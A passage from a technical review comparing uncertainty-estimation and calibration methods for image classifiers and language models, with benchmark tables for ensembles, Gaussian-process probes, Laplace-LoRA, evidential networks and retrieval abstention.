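| Ordinary network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| SNGP | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.847 | 0.884 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.861 | 0.890 |
| Posterior Network | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.837 | 0.887 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |

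The credal wrapper uses the same ten trained networks as the deep ensemble. For each class, it takes the lowest and highest probability from any network, and it measures uncertainty by how much the entropy can vary within those limits. It detected unfamiliar images better than the deep ensemble in all four tests, so an ensemble's value depends partly on how the user measures disagreement among its networks.

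SNGP did much worse in a later benchmark than in its original tests. For distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, Liu and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.960 for SNGP and 0.947 for an ensemble. Hofman and colleagues measured 0.884 for SNGP, while the ensemble's figure was almost unchanged at 0.948. The two studies used different networks and uncertainty scores. Liu and colleagues also tuned the kernel amplitude on validation data, whereas Hofman and colleagues list fixed settings for SNGP. The lower result shows that SNGP is difficult to transfer to a new setting, but it does not refute the original measurements. It also makes Gillis and Trappenberg's rating of medium to high for SNGP look generous, since that rating relies on the developers' own tests.

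The Posterior Network was barely better than chance on ImageNet, possibly because its density model used only 16 features per image, which is very few for separating a thousand classes. Hofman and colleagues think the weak results of both evidential methods support the theoretical criticism of how such networks represent epistemic uncertainty.

### A test with known probabilities

Photographs come with labels but not true class probabilities. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, instead generated points in a plane from two overlapping classes, so they could calculate the correct probability at every point. They compared six methods, including a GP classifier, an ensemble, evidential deep learning and Monte Carlo dropout, which averages predictions from many passes through one network with random units switched off. The training sets had 250 to 10,000 points.

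All six methods were reasonably well calibrated where training points were common, and they improved with more data. Most also became more certain or stayed the same, as they should, but the evidential network became less certain.

Far beyond the training data, the ensemble and the dropout network showed almost no uncertainty. This fits the theorem about ReLU networks. If every member of an ensemble becomes extremely confident far from the data and they all predict the same class, their average is extremely confident too. The evidential network also showed almost no uncertainty at the greatest distances. The GP's uncertainty rose away from the data, and its probabilities moved towards one half.

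The GP's uncertainty far from the data shrank as the training set grew, because the fitted prior variance of the kernel became smaller. The GP also failed to give high uncertainty far from the data in a further test where both classes had exactly the same distribution. Only the sixth method, a mixture model that estimates how common each kind of point is, gave high uncertainty there. When labels are pure noise, the best-fitting GP is probably an almost flat function with a small variance everywhere, which would explain the failure.

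Caution also has a price in calibration. On one dataset, the neural networks happened to extrapolate almost perfectly into the sparse outer region, while the GP's probabilities were too close to one half and scored worse. Grefsrud and colleagues explain the conflict with a simple estimate. If s of N labels at some point belong to class 1, the estimated probability is

(s + a) / (N + 2a),

where a sets the strength of a prior that favours neither class. With a = 0, the estimate is correct on average, but a single label of class 1 makes it 100%. With a = 1, the same label gives 67%, and no labels at all give 50%. The cautious estimate is biased wherever data are scarce, and the bias fades as labels accumulate. A method should therefore not get one combined score for familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

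Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising from their three artificial datasets. A GP also has an easy task when its inputs are two coordinates, because distance in the plane is meaningful, unlike distance between images' pixel values.

### Do the gains survive temperature scaling?

Some of an ensemble's gain in calibration comes from lower confidence. The top probability of the averaged prediction cannot exceed the average of the members' top probabilities, so averaging tends to lower confidence, while it usually raises accuracy. This improves calibration when the members are overconfident, but makes the ensemble underconfident when they are already calibrated. For example, ten networks with 80% confidence and 80% accuracy might form an ensemble with 77% confidence and 82% accuracy. A temperature below 1, fitted after averaging, would correct the underconfidence.

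Ashukha and colleagues found in 2020 that the usual scores on familiar data exaggerate the gains from ensembles unless the comparison controls for calibration. Rahaman and Thiery found in 2021, according to Gillis and Trappenberg, that the advantage of ensembles narrows once their members are calibrated.

The 2026 figures allow a rough comparison of the ensemble with temperature scaling alone for OOD detection. With ImageNet, the ensemble raised AUROC on far images by 0.041 over the ordinary network, and temperature scaling raised it by 0.024. On near images, temperature scaling did slightly better than the ensemble. With CIFAR-10, temperature scaling raised AUROC on near images by only 0.002, while the ensemble raised it by 0.029. The ensemble therefore still has an advantage over temperature scaling on CIFAR-10, and a smaller one on far images with ImageNet.

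Neither SNGP nor evidential networks beat even the uncorrected network in abstention or OOD detection. Their calibration is less settled, because SNGP's original tests did not include temperature scaling.

### Why the rankings change

A classifier can be good at detecting its errors and still score low on abstention, because the abstention score also depends on accuracy. For example, a classifier with 60% accuracy that is more uncertain about every wrong answer than about any right one would have perfect error detection. Its abstention score would be only 0.906, because it would have to reject 40% of the cases to remove all its errors. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.927 with imperfect error detection because it makes fewer errors. For the same reason, Mucsányi and colleagues could find evidential networks best at error detection and still rank them low for abstention.

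Rankings also change with the dataset. On nine of the 13 tasks in that benchmark, the methods' rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had a rank correlation of 0.5 or less. Results on small images are therefore a poor guide to which method will work best on large ones.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection results depend on how closely the test images match those used to fit the detector. In the 2024 benchmark, the best detector of moderately corrupted ImageNet photographs used the Mahalanobis distance between an image's features and those of each class. Mucsányi and colleagues had fitted it to that same level of corruption. Deep and shallow ensembles did better at the next level up, and the Mahalanobis detector did worse than the ordinary network at the two highest levels.

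Changing the formula for uncertainty can reverse the ranking of methods, even when the trained models stay the same. When Hofman and colleagues measured epistemic uncertainty with entropy on NINCO, a set of photographs without any ImageNet objects, last-layer Laplace had an AUROC of 0.870 and the deep ensemble 0.849. With a formula based on the Brier score, Laplace had 0.758 and the ensemble 0.787. A third formula counts only disagreement about the most likely class, so it gives zero whenever all samples choose the same class. With this formula, SNGP's AUROC on photographs of plants and animals fell from 0.781 to 0.506, which is close to chance.

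### Do the methods know what they don't know?

Methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty often produce values that are nearly redundant with their estimates of aleatoric uncertainty. Mucsányi and colleagues split the entropy of 12 methods' predictions into these two parts and found rank correlations of at least 0.78 between them on ImageNet. They estimate that at most 0.45 of this correlation is explained by ambiguous images also being rarer in the training data. For a network with a GP output layer, the aleatoric part even detected corrupted images better than the epistemic part.

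Another test uses images that many people have labelled. The spread of their labels approximates the true class probabilities, which can then be compared with the range of an ensemble's predictions. Hofman and colleagues trained ten networks on microscope images of mouse bone, with about 15 human labels per image. The probabilities estimated from the human labels fell within the range of the networks' predictions for only 3% of these images, compared with 27% for a small set of MRI scans and 23% for artificial shapes.

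These shares somewhat understate the ensembles' performance, because fifteen labels give only a rough estimate of the true probabilities and a unanimous vote gives probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, which networks rarely output. Even so, 3% is too low to treat an ensemble's range as an interval that probably contains the true probability. Disagreement within an ensemble is useful for ranking inputs, but it does not measure how wrong the probabilities may be.

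### Costs and results side by side

The last table combines results from these benchmarks with those from tests of the individual methods. Computing requirements are given as multiples of those for one ordinary network. None of the three benchmarks includes GPD or Dirichlet calibration, so the entries for those two methods rest on narrower evidence. "Reports ignorance" means the method returns a measure of epistemic uncertainty, accurate or not.

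| Method | Training cost | Prediction cost | Network needs retraining? | Calibration on familiar data | Behaviour under shift | Reports ignorance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Seconds, plus held-out labels | 1 | No | Good for the top class | Can stay overconfident | No |
| Dirichlet calibration, structured matrix scaling | Seconds to hours, plus held-out labels | 1 | No | Good for single classes too, with a suitable penalty | Correction stays fixed, as with temperature scaling | No |
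| GPD | One GP regression per class | One GP prediction per class, plus sampling | No network needed | Good if a is well chosen | Returns to equal probabilities far away, if the kernel suits the data | Yes, perhaps too little where classes overlap |
| Last-layer Laplace | One pass through the training data | About 1 | No | Good on ImageNet | Better OOD detection than an ordinary network on ImageNet, worse on CIFAR-10 | Yes, for the last layer only |
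| SNGP | Slightly above 1 | Slightly above 1 | Yes | Good in its developers' tests | Mixed: good in its developers' tests, weak in 2026 | Yes, for the last layer only |
| Evidential network | About 1 | 1 | Yes | Varies with loss and penalty | Weak OOD detection in 2026 | Yes, but the developer's settings fix the amount |
| Deep ensemble of M networks | M | M | Yes, M times | Good, best with its own temperature | Most graceful on corrupted images, but can be certain far from the data | Yes, as disagreement |

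## How are these methods applied to pretrained models, including language models?

SNGP and evidential networks need special training, but few users of a large model can retrain it from scratch, because doing so is very expensive and the original training data are often unavailable. Adjusting all the weights on a small new dataset is affordable but can make the model less accurate. In *Evidential Transformation Network*, Chun, Park and colleagues (2026) continued to train a ResNet-50 on a fifth of ImageNet's validation photographs, and its accuracy fell to 46%, compared with 80% for a method that left the weights unchanged. A drop this large suggests that poor training settings also contributed.

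Most recent methods freeze the pretrained weights. They train a small classifier on the model's stored features, correct its outputs, or add a small number of new weights.

### Gaussian process probes

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. Researchers use probes to find out which concepts a model represents. Wang, Ku and colleagues (2023) point out in *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* that a probe's probability can be near one half for several reasons, although researchers usually conclude that a model has no concept of "fruit" if a probe for it returns 50% for every image.

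In their example, everyone knows what an olive is, but only about 60% of people call it a fruit, because the concept of fruit is fuzzy. Someone who sees one olive in a martini glass and learns that it is a "blicket", an invented word, may also be 60% sure that an olive on a tree is a blicket, but only because they have seen a single example.

GPP separates these cases by applying two-class GPD to the activations of a frozen model. It doesn't require gradients, the original training data or knowledge of the architecture. It differs from ordinary GPD in its prior, label weights and kernel.

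In ordinary GPD, the latent functions usually start from a mean of zero. GPP instead chooses the prior so that, before any labels arrive, the probability of the concept approximately follows a Beta(ε, ε) distribution. Both latent functions then have

prior variance v = log(1 + 1/ε) and prior mean log ε − v/2.

Setting ε below 1 assumes that most inputs clearly do or don't belong to the concept, and setting it above 1 assumes that the concept is fuzzy. A positive label changes the Beta distribution at its input to Beta(ε + s, ε), where s is the strength of one observation. GPD corresponds to s = 1, while Wang and colleagues used s = 5 and ε = 0.1 in their main experiments.

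With these settings, the prior mean is −3.50 and the prior variance is 2.40. A positive label gives the first latent function a target of 1.54 with a noise variance of 0.18. It gives the second a target of −3.50, which equals the prior mean, so the label reduces that function's variance without changing its mean. The next table shows the results of applying the regression formulas to labels at a single input, with a range of one standard deviation of the logit on either side of its mean.

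| Labels at the input | Average probability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.90 |
| One positive | 0.98 | 0.97 to 1.00 |
| One positive, one negative | 0.50 | 0.36 to 0.64 |
| Ten positive, ten negative | 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.55 |

An ordinary probe returns only the average, which is 0.50 in three rows, so it does not show the range shrinking as evidence for a fuzzy concept accumulates.

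The kernel is v times the cosine similarity between two activation vectors, each with a constant 1 appended. This amounts to a distribution over linear classifiers of the kind a network's next layer would apply to the same activations.

GPP outputs three numbers for each input. The judged probability is the average probability of the concept. "Alea" is the expected entropy of the label, which measures the aleatoric part of the uncertainty and cannot exceed ln 2 ≈ 0.69. "Episteme" is the negative entropy of the distribution over the probability, so it rises without limit as that distribution narrows.

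| Question about an olive | Judged probability | Episteme | Alea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a fruit? | 57% | 2.3 | 0.63 |
| Is it a blicket? | 91% | 0.49 | 0.22 |

The answer for "fruit" is close to the human figure, with high episteme and nearly maximal alea. For "blicket", the low episteme correctly reflects a lack of evidence, but the 91% is a problem, because Wang and colleagues call it irrational for a probe to give a probability near 0 or 1 when its episteme is low. The first table suggests that the 91% arises because a single example is enough to produce an extreme probability when the strength is 5 and the prior favors clear-cut concepts. A user who looks only at the judged probability would therefore be misled about new concepts.

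### How well do the probes work?

The main tests used computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes with known labels. As a plain classifier, GPP did about as well as a linear probe, and for some concepts ten labelled examples were enough. Both probes found colour information in a network trained only to recognise shapes and sizes, which makes sense in hindsight because colour is the only cue that separates an object from its background.

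Wang and colleagues created fuzzy concepts by randomly changing some positive labels to negative. They compared GPP with an ensemble of 100 linear probes, each trained on a random resample of the same examples. When half the positive labels remained, the correct probability for an originally positive image was 0.5. With eight or more examples, the ensemble gave most individual images a probability near 0 or 1, and only the average over many images came close to 0.5. GPP's probabilities were centred on 0.5 once its episteme was high. The ensemble probably gave extreme probabilities because a linear probe with hundreds of inputs can fit any eight labels perfectly, so resampling produces many confident probes.

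For out-of-distribution detection, the probes learned to distinguish ten pairs of ImageNet animal groups, such as dogs and snakes, using the activations of two frozen networks. The variance of GPP's latent function detected unfamiliar images about as well as the best of four other methods on each task. But all the unfamiliar images were random pixel noise, which is very easy to tell from a photograph. The test did not cover harder cases, such as giving a picture of a horse to a probe trained on dogs and snakes.

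GPP's kernel depends mainly on the direction of an activation vector and hardly on its length, which is a further reason for caution. For example, the activations (3, 0) and (300, 0) have a correlation of 0.95, so labels at the first leave little uncertainty about the second, even though it is a hundred times further from the origin. GPP also needs access to activations, which the providers of many commercial models don't give.

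### Gaussian processes that correct a finished network

A GP can also correct a network's confidence directly. Each labelled example has a residual, which is 1 minus the confidence if the network's prediction was right and 0 minus the confidence if it was wrong. GP regression predicts the residual for a new input from the network's features and confidence, and the user adds the predicted residual to the confidence. Suppose a network is 90% confident about ten similar images and right about seven of them. The residuals are 0.1 for the seven and −0.9 for the three, so their mean is −0.2 and the corrected confidence is about 70%.

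Unlike temperature scaling, this method can give different corrections to two inputs with the same logits. It also returns a variance for each correction. But it adjusts only the top class, and the corrected value can fall below 0 or above 1.

Earlier calibrators of this kind took features from a single layer. Lee and Kim (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*, found that the best layer varied from network to network and could be identified only from the test labels. Their method uses all the layers. Its kernel adds the similarities between the features, between the confidences, and between the layers the features come from.

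They tested it on two difficult applications outside language, recognising ten kinds of military vehicle in radar images taken from new angles and classifying simulated telescope observations of stars and other objects whose brightness changes. In the telescope data, the training objects were mostly nearby, while the test objects were fainter, more distant and sometimes of unknown types. Both are benchmarks, not deployed systems, but the changes between training and test data resemble those in real use.

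| Network and data | Test accuracy | ECE: none | ECE: temperature | ECE: GP | Log loss: none | Log loss: temperature | Log loss: GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard convolutional network, radar | 97.9% | 0.011 | 0.021 | 0.008 | 0.080 | 0.512 | 0.075 |
| All-convolutional network, radar | 76.4% | 0.183 | 0.169 | 0.085 | 1.247 | 1.045 | 1.401 |
| ResNet-18, radar | 92.8% | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.030 | 0.228 | 0.228 | 0.236 |
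| Recurrent network, telescope | 30.4% | 0.268 | 0.225 | 0.165 | 2.181 | 1.965 | 2.135 |

The GP calibrator has the lowest ECE in all four rows, but temperature scaling has lower log loss in three of them. The exception is the first row, where the network made no errors on the validation set. The fitted temperature therefore fell to nearly zero (0.03), a failure that theory predicts.

The GP's advantage in ECE also depends on how the features are condensed. For the radar images, the table shows the better of two methods, judged on the test set, so a user could not make this choice in advance. With the other method, the first network's ECE was 0.014, worse than with no correction.

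The variances, the main reason to prefer a GP to temperature scaling, were unusable. For the all-convolutional network, the average variance was 0.62, although a quantity between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 0.25. For the telescope data, it was 0.00001, a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, while the average error in confidence was 16.5 points. Lee and Kim attribute the poor variances on the telescope data to the kernel's settings.

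### Two kinds of calibration in a language model

A language model is a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary. Next-token calibration means that, of all the tokens the model gives a 30% probability, about 30% turn out to be the next token in real text. For a multiple-choice question, next-token calibration is also answer calibration, because the whole answer is a single token (A, B, C or D).

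Calibration of answers, or semantic calibration, concerns the meaning of a response. Asked for the capital of France, a model may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a complete sentence. The probability of any one wording is a poor guide to the probability that the answer is Paris, so Nakkiran and colleagues grouped 50 sampled responses to each question by meaning. They assigned each text to an answer using a rule they call a collapsing function. For mathematics, this was usually a simple program that extracted the final answer.

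A model that reasons step by step can have one kind of calibration without the other. Suppose 60 of 100 sampled chains of reasoning end in 12 and the rest end in various other numbers. At the end of each chain, the model may give that chain's number a token probability of 99%, because the number follows from the reasoning just written. But the model's confidence in 12 as an answer is only 60%.

### What later training and reasoning change

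Both kinds of calibration are fairly good after pretraining, but Mattei and Loureiro note that reinforcement learning and chain-of-thought reasoning may make them worse. For example, next-token probabilities on MMLU are less well calibrated in instruction-tuned models than in base models.

The kind of fine-tuning affects calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on open questions. The base model and a version trained on example conversations with log loss were fairly well calibrated. A third version, which had also been trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), was much worse. DPO uses pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, but its loss does not reward matching the true frequency of correct answers. Three models are too few to establish the cause, but the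 result fits the explanation that training with a proper scoring rule, such as log loss, preserves calibration.

Chain-of-thought reasoning made base models underconfident in mathematics, whereas the usual fault is overconfidence. The same models were calibrated in mathematics when they had to answer immediately, so the subject itself did not cause the underconfidence. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often won by a small margin. For example, if 55% of the samples agree on the right answer to every question and the rest are scattered, accuracy is 100% but confidence is 55%. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned step by step were also underconfident on school-level problems, but they were overconfident on harder, competition-level problems.

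The theory predicts calibration only where a model can predict its own distribution of answers from the question alone. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on several Qwen models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each one, they trained a small add-on to predict which answers the model would give, without the intermediate reasoning. The models were well calibrated where the add-on predicted well and poorly calibrated where it failed. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so a developer could use it to warn of poor calibration before collecting labels. Model size had little effect on calibration. Among base models that answered directly, calibration error showed no relation to accuracy.

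### Free text has no fixed list of classes

Most methods in the preceding sections assume the same K classes for every input, but free text has no fixed list of classes. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different ten-token texts, and the relevant answers depend on the question. "Paris" and "Rome" can be sensible classes for one question but useless for another. A collapsing function can create classes afterwards by grouping texts, but the confidence then depends on the grouping. For example, counting "Paris" and "Paris, Texas" as one answer instead of two changes the confidence without any change to the model.

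CLIP, a model that links images and text, is an intermediate case. The user writes the class list at the time of use, as short descriptions such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP measures the similarity between the image and each description. Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, turn these similarities, which lie between −1 and 1, into a Dirichlet distribution:

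αₖ = exp((similarityₖ + 1)/τ′).

If τ′ equals CLIP's own temperature, the mean of this distribution is exactly CLIP's softmax output. The distribution adds the total α₀, which the researchers wanted because small, deliberate changes to an image often made CLIP both wrong and less uncertain. They fine-tune CLIP's image encoder so that the whole Dirichlet distribution for an altered image stays close to the one for the original. They report better calibrated uncertainty on altered images across 16 classification datasets, with little loss of accuracy on unaltered ones.

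The total can at best help to rank images by uncertainty, because it is still not a count of evidence. With their setting of τ′ = 0.07, similarities of 0.30 and 0.20 give concentration parameters of about 116 million and 28 million. If these were pseudo-counts, CLIP would have seen 144 million labels for that one image.

### Learned temperatures

Temperature scaling doesn't require a fixed list of classes, because it can divide any set of logits by a single number. Mattei and Loureiro cite two groups that used labelled data in 2024 to learn temperatures for language models whose calibration had worsened. One group inferred the temperature with variational Bayesian methods.

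The temperature, which most users know as a manual setting that makes generated text more or less varied, also changes any confidence estimate based on repeated sampling. If a model gives two one-word answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1, the first appears in about 69% of samples at temperature 0.5. Agreement caused by the temperature setting can therefore be mistaken for the model's confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 throughout.

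A learned temperature can also vary with the input. Adaptive temperature scaling (AdaTS) describes the features of each class with a Gaussian distribution and uses a small network to compute a temperature from the input's position among these distributions. In ImageNet tests by Chun and colleagues, AdaTS and a single fixed scale were slightly better than the group's own method at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones, but much worse at detecting unfamiliar images with a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

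### Uncertainty in a few added weights

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way to fine-tune a language model without changing its original weights. It adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix and trains only the thin ones. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, it trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

This makes Bayesian methods affordable. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), in which Yang and colleagues introduced Laplace-LoRA, also explains why fine-tuning is the right place for them. Pretraining uses so much data that base models seem reasonably calibrated anyway, whereas fine-tuning often harms calibration. Laplace-LoRA starts from a finished adapter with weights θ̂. The method has four steps, which *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark of such methods, sets out:

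1. Give the adapter's weights a Gaussian prior with variance 1/λ.
2. Measure how sharply the training loss curves around θ̂, as a matrix F, and approximate the posterior of the weights by a Gaussian with mean θ̂ and covariance Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹.
3. For a new input, treat the logits as a linear function of the weights with slope J. The logits are then Gaussian, with the fine-tuned model's logits as their mean and JΣJᵀ as their covariance.
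4. Draw samples of the logits, apply the softmax and average.

Suppose an adapter had a single weight, with F = 90 and λ = 10, so the weight has variance 0.01. For a question where the logit has slope 20, the variance of the logit is 400 × 0.01 = 4, and a mean logit of 2 gives a probability of 0.78 instead of 0.88. For a question with slope 2, the variance of the logit is 0.04 and the probability hardly changes. The method reduces confidence most where small changes in the adapter would change the answer.

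A full covariance matrix for even one 4,096 × 8 adapter matrix would have about a billion entries. Laplace-LoRA therefore approximates the curvature with the Kronecker product of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and an 8 × 8 matrix, which together have about 17 million entries. The resulting variance covers only uncertainty in the adapter's weights, so it contains no information about whether the frozen model learned something false in pretraining.

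*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) builds uncertainty into the model during fine-tuning. It uses the fact that LoRA has the same mathematical structure as a sparse GP with inducing points. A small set of random variables serve as the inducing points and determine the adapter. As their uncertainty goes to zero, the method reduces to ordinary LoRA. The method adds about 420,000 parameters and takes about 1.2 times as long to train. On models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, it lowered ECE by up to 84% and log loss by up to 76%. These are best cases, and ECE can still be considerable after an 84% reduction if it was very large to begin with.

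### Evidential outputs for multiple-choice questions

A developer can also fine-tune a pretrained model with an evidential loss. IB-EDL refines this approach with the information bottleneck principle, under which a model should keep only the information about its input that it needs to predict the label. This is meant to keep the model from treating irrelevant details as evidence and becoming overconfident.

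The Evidential Transformation Network (ETN) leaves the model unchanged. A small network reads the last hidden layer and outputs a Gamma distribution over a positive number A. The concentration parameters are

αₖ = softplus(A × zₖ) + bₖ,

where zₖ is the frozen model's logit and bₖ a learned constant. ETN averages the resulting class probabilities over about ten draws of A. Multiplying all logits by the same positive number keeps them in order, as in temperature scaling. Chun and colleagues also tried a separate multiplier per class and a full matrix, but these often lowered accuracy.

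ETN has a weakness because it uses logits trained with a softmax. Logits of (4, 1, 0) and (3, 0, −1) give the same softmax probabilities, with 0.94 for the top class, so ordinary training does not favor either set. With every bₖ equal to 1 and A equal to 100, however, ETN gives the top class 0.80 in the first case and 0.99 in the second. Increasing A does not close this gap. ETN's loss also fixes the total evidence in advance, at around 10,000, so it is open to the same criticism as other evidential training.

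For their language tests, Chun and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B and two sets of multiple-choice questions, RACE (reading comprehension) and OBQA (elementary science). They restricted the model's output to the tokens A, B, C and D. The table shows accuracy and the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR), which is high when the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A random ranking has an AUPR equal to the accuracy. The last column shows how well the model's confidence separates OBQA questions from unfamiliar ones.

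| Method | RACE accuracy | RACE AUPR | OBQA accuracy | OBQA AUPR | AUPR, unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 89.5 | 97.1 | 87.1 | 96.9 | 89.8 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 89.7 | 96.9 | 86.4 | 97.2 | 89.0 |
| Evidential fine-tuning | 84.9 | 91.7 | 80.3 | 85.6 | 79.9 |
| IB-EDL | 86.0 | 96.2 | 81.6 | 94.3 | 89.7 |
| ETN | 89.7 | 97.6 | 88.8 | 97.2 | 91.7 |

Evidential fine-tuning makes the ranking of answers by confidence worse. IB-EDL reverses much of this loss, but both methods still do worse than ordinary fine-tuning on familiar questions. ETN does slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning. AUPR depends only on the order of the confidences, so these results don't show whether any of the methods is calibrated.

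The same comparison gives Laplace-LoRA an AUPR of 65.0 on RACE with an accuracy of 88.7%. This is arithmetically impossible, because the AUPR at that accuracy would be 72 even if every wrong answer had a higher confidence than every right one. The AUPR of 51.3 on OBQA is also below the possible minimum. The evaluation of Laplace-LoRA must contain an error, so it is not evidence against the method.

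### Abstaining when the documents don't help

Retrieval systems search a collection of documents and give a language model the passages they find along with the question. The system should answer "I don't know" when neither the model nor the passages contain the answer. Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, apply evidential outputs to open questions by redefining the classes as four states of knowledge that are the same for every question. Their Dirichlet distribution covers the four combinations of whether the model can answer without help and whether the passages contain the answer.

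To label the training questions, the researchers sampled several answers from the model without passages and checked how often they were right. GPT-4o judged whether the passages contained the answer. The preferred response is the correct answer if either the model's own knowledge or the passages contain it. If neither does, the preferred response is "I don't know", and training penalizes even a correct guess.

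Two evidential outputs estimate the state, one from the question with its passages and one from the question alone. Each divides a total of 1 among "supported", "unsupported" and ignorance, where the share for ignorance is the vacuity, K/α₀. A conflict score then multiplies the opposing shares. If the output with passages gives 0.75 to "supported" and 0.05 to "unsupported", and the output without them gives 0.10 and 0.70, the conflict is

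0.10 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.53.

If either output has no evidence, the conflict is zero. Questions with high conflict and reliable passages get more weight when the model learns which response to prefer.

This score compares two estimates of whether the retrieved passages contain the answer, one made from the question alone and one made after the model has read the passages. Both "supported" states mean that the passages contain the answer, whether or not the model could answer without them, so the first estimate is a prediction of what the search will find. Shin and colleagues describe the score more broadly, as the conflict between the model's memory and the retrieved text, but it does not check whether the model's own answer contradicts the passages.

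On three sets of open questions, the researchers combined the quality of answers and abstentions into one F1 score between 0 and 1. ERA scored 0.545 with Qwen3-8B and 0.604 with Llama-3.1-8B. The best alternative, which uses preferred and rejected responses but no evidential outputs to learn when to abstain, scored 0.465 and 0.524. On questions about events from 2010 to 2025, ERA's F1 for answers was about twice that of this alternative, which refused too often.

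Results differed greatly between the models, which the combined score doesn't show. With Llama, ERA abstained on 76% of the questions it could not answer, but with Qwen it abstained on only 41%, compared with 48% for the alternative. Replacing ordinary log loss with the evidential loss also lowered ECE in all four states. But this ECE is calculated from probabilities for states of knowledge, so a user still doesn't learn how likely a particular answer is to be right.
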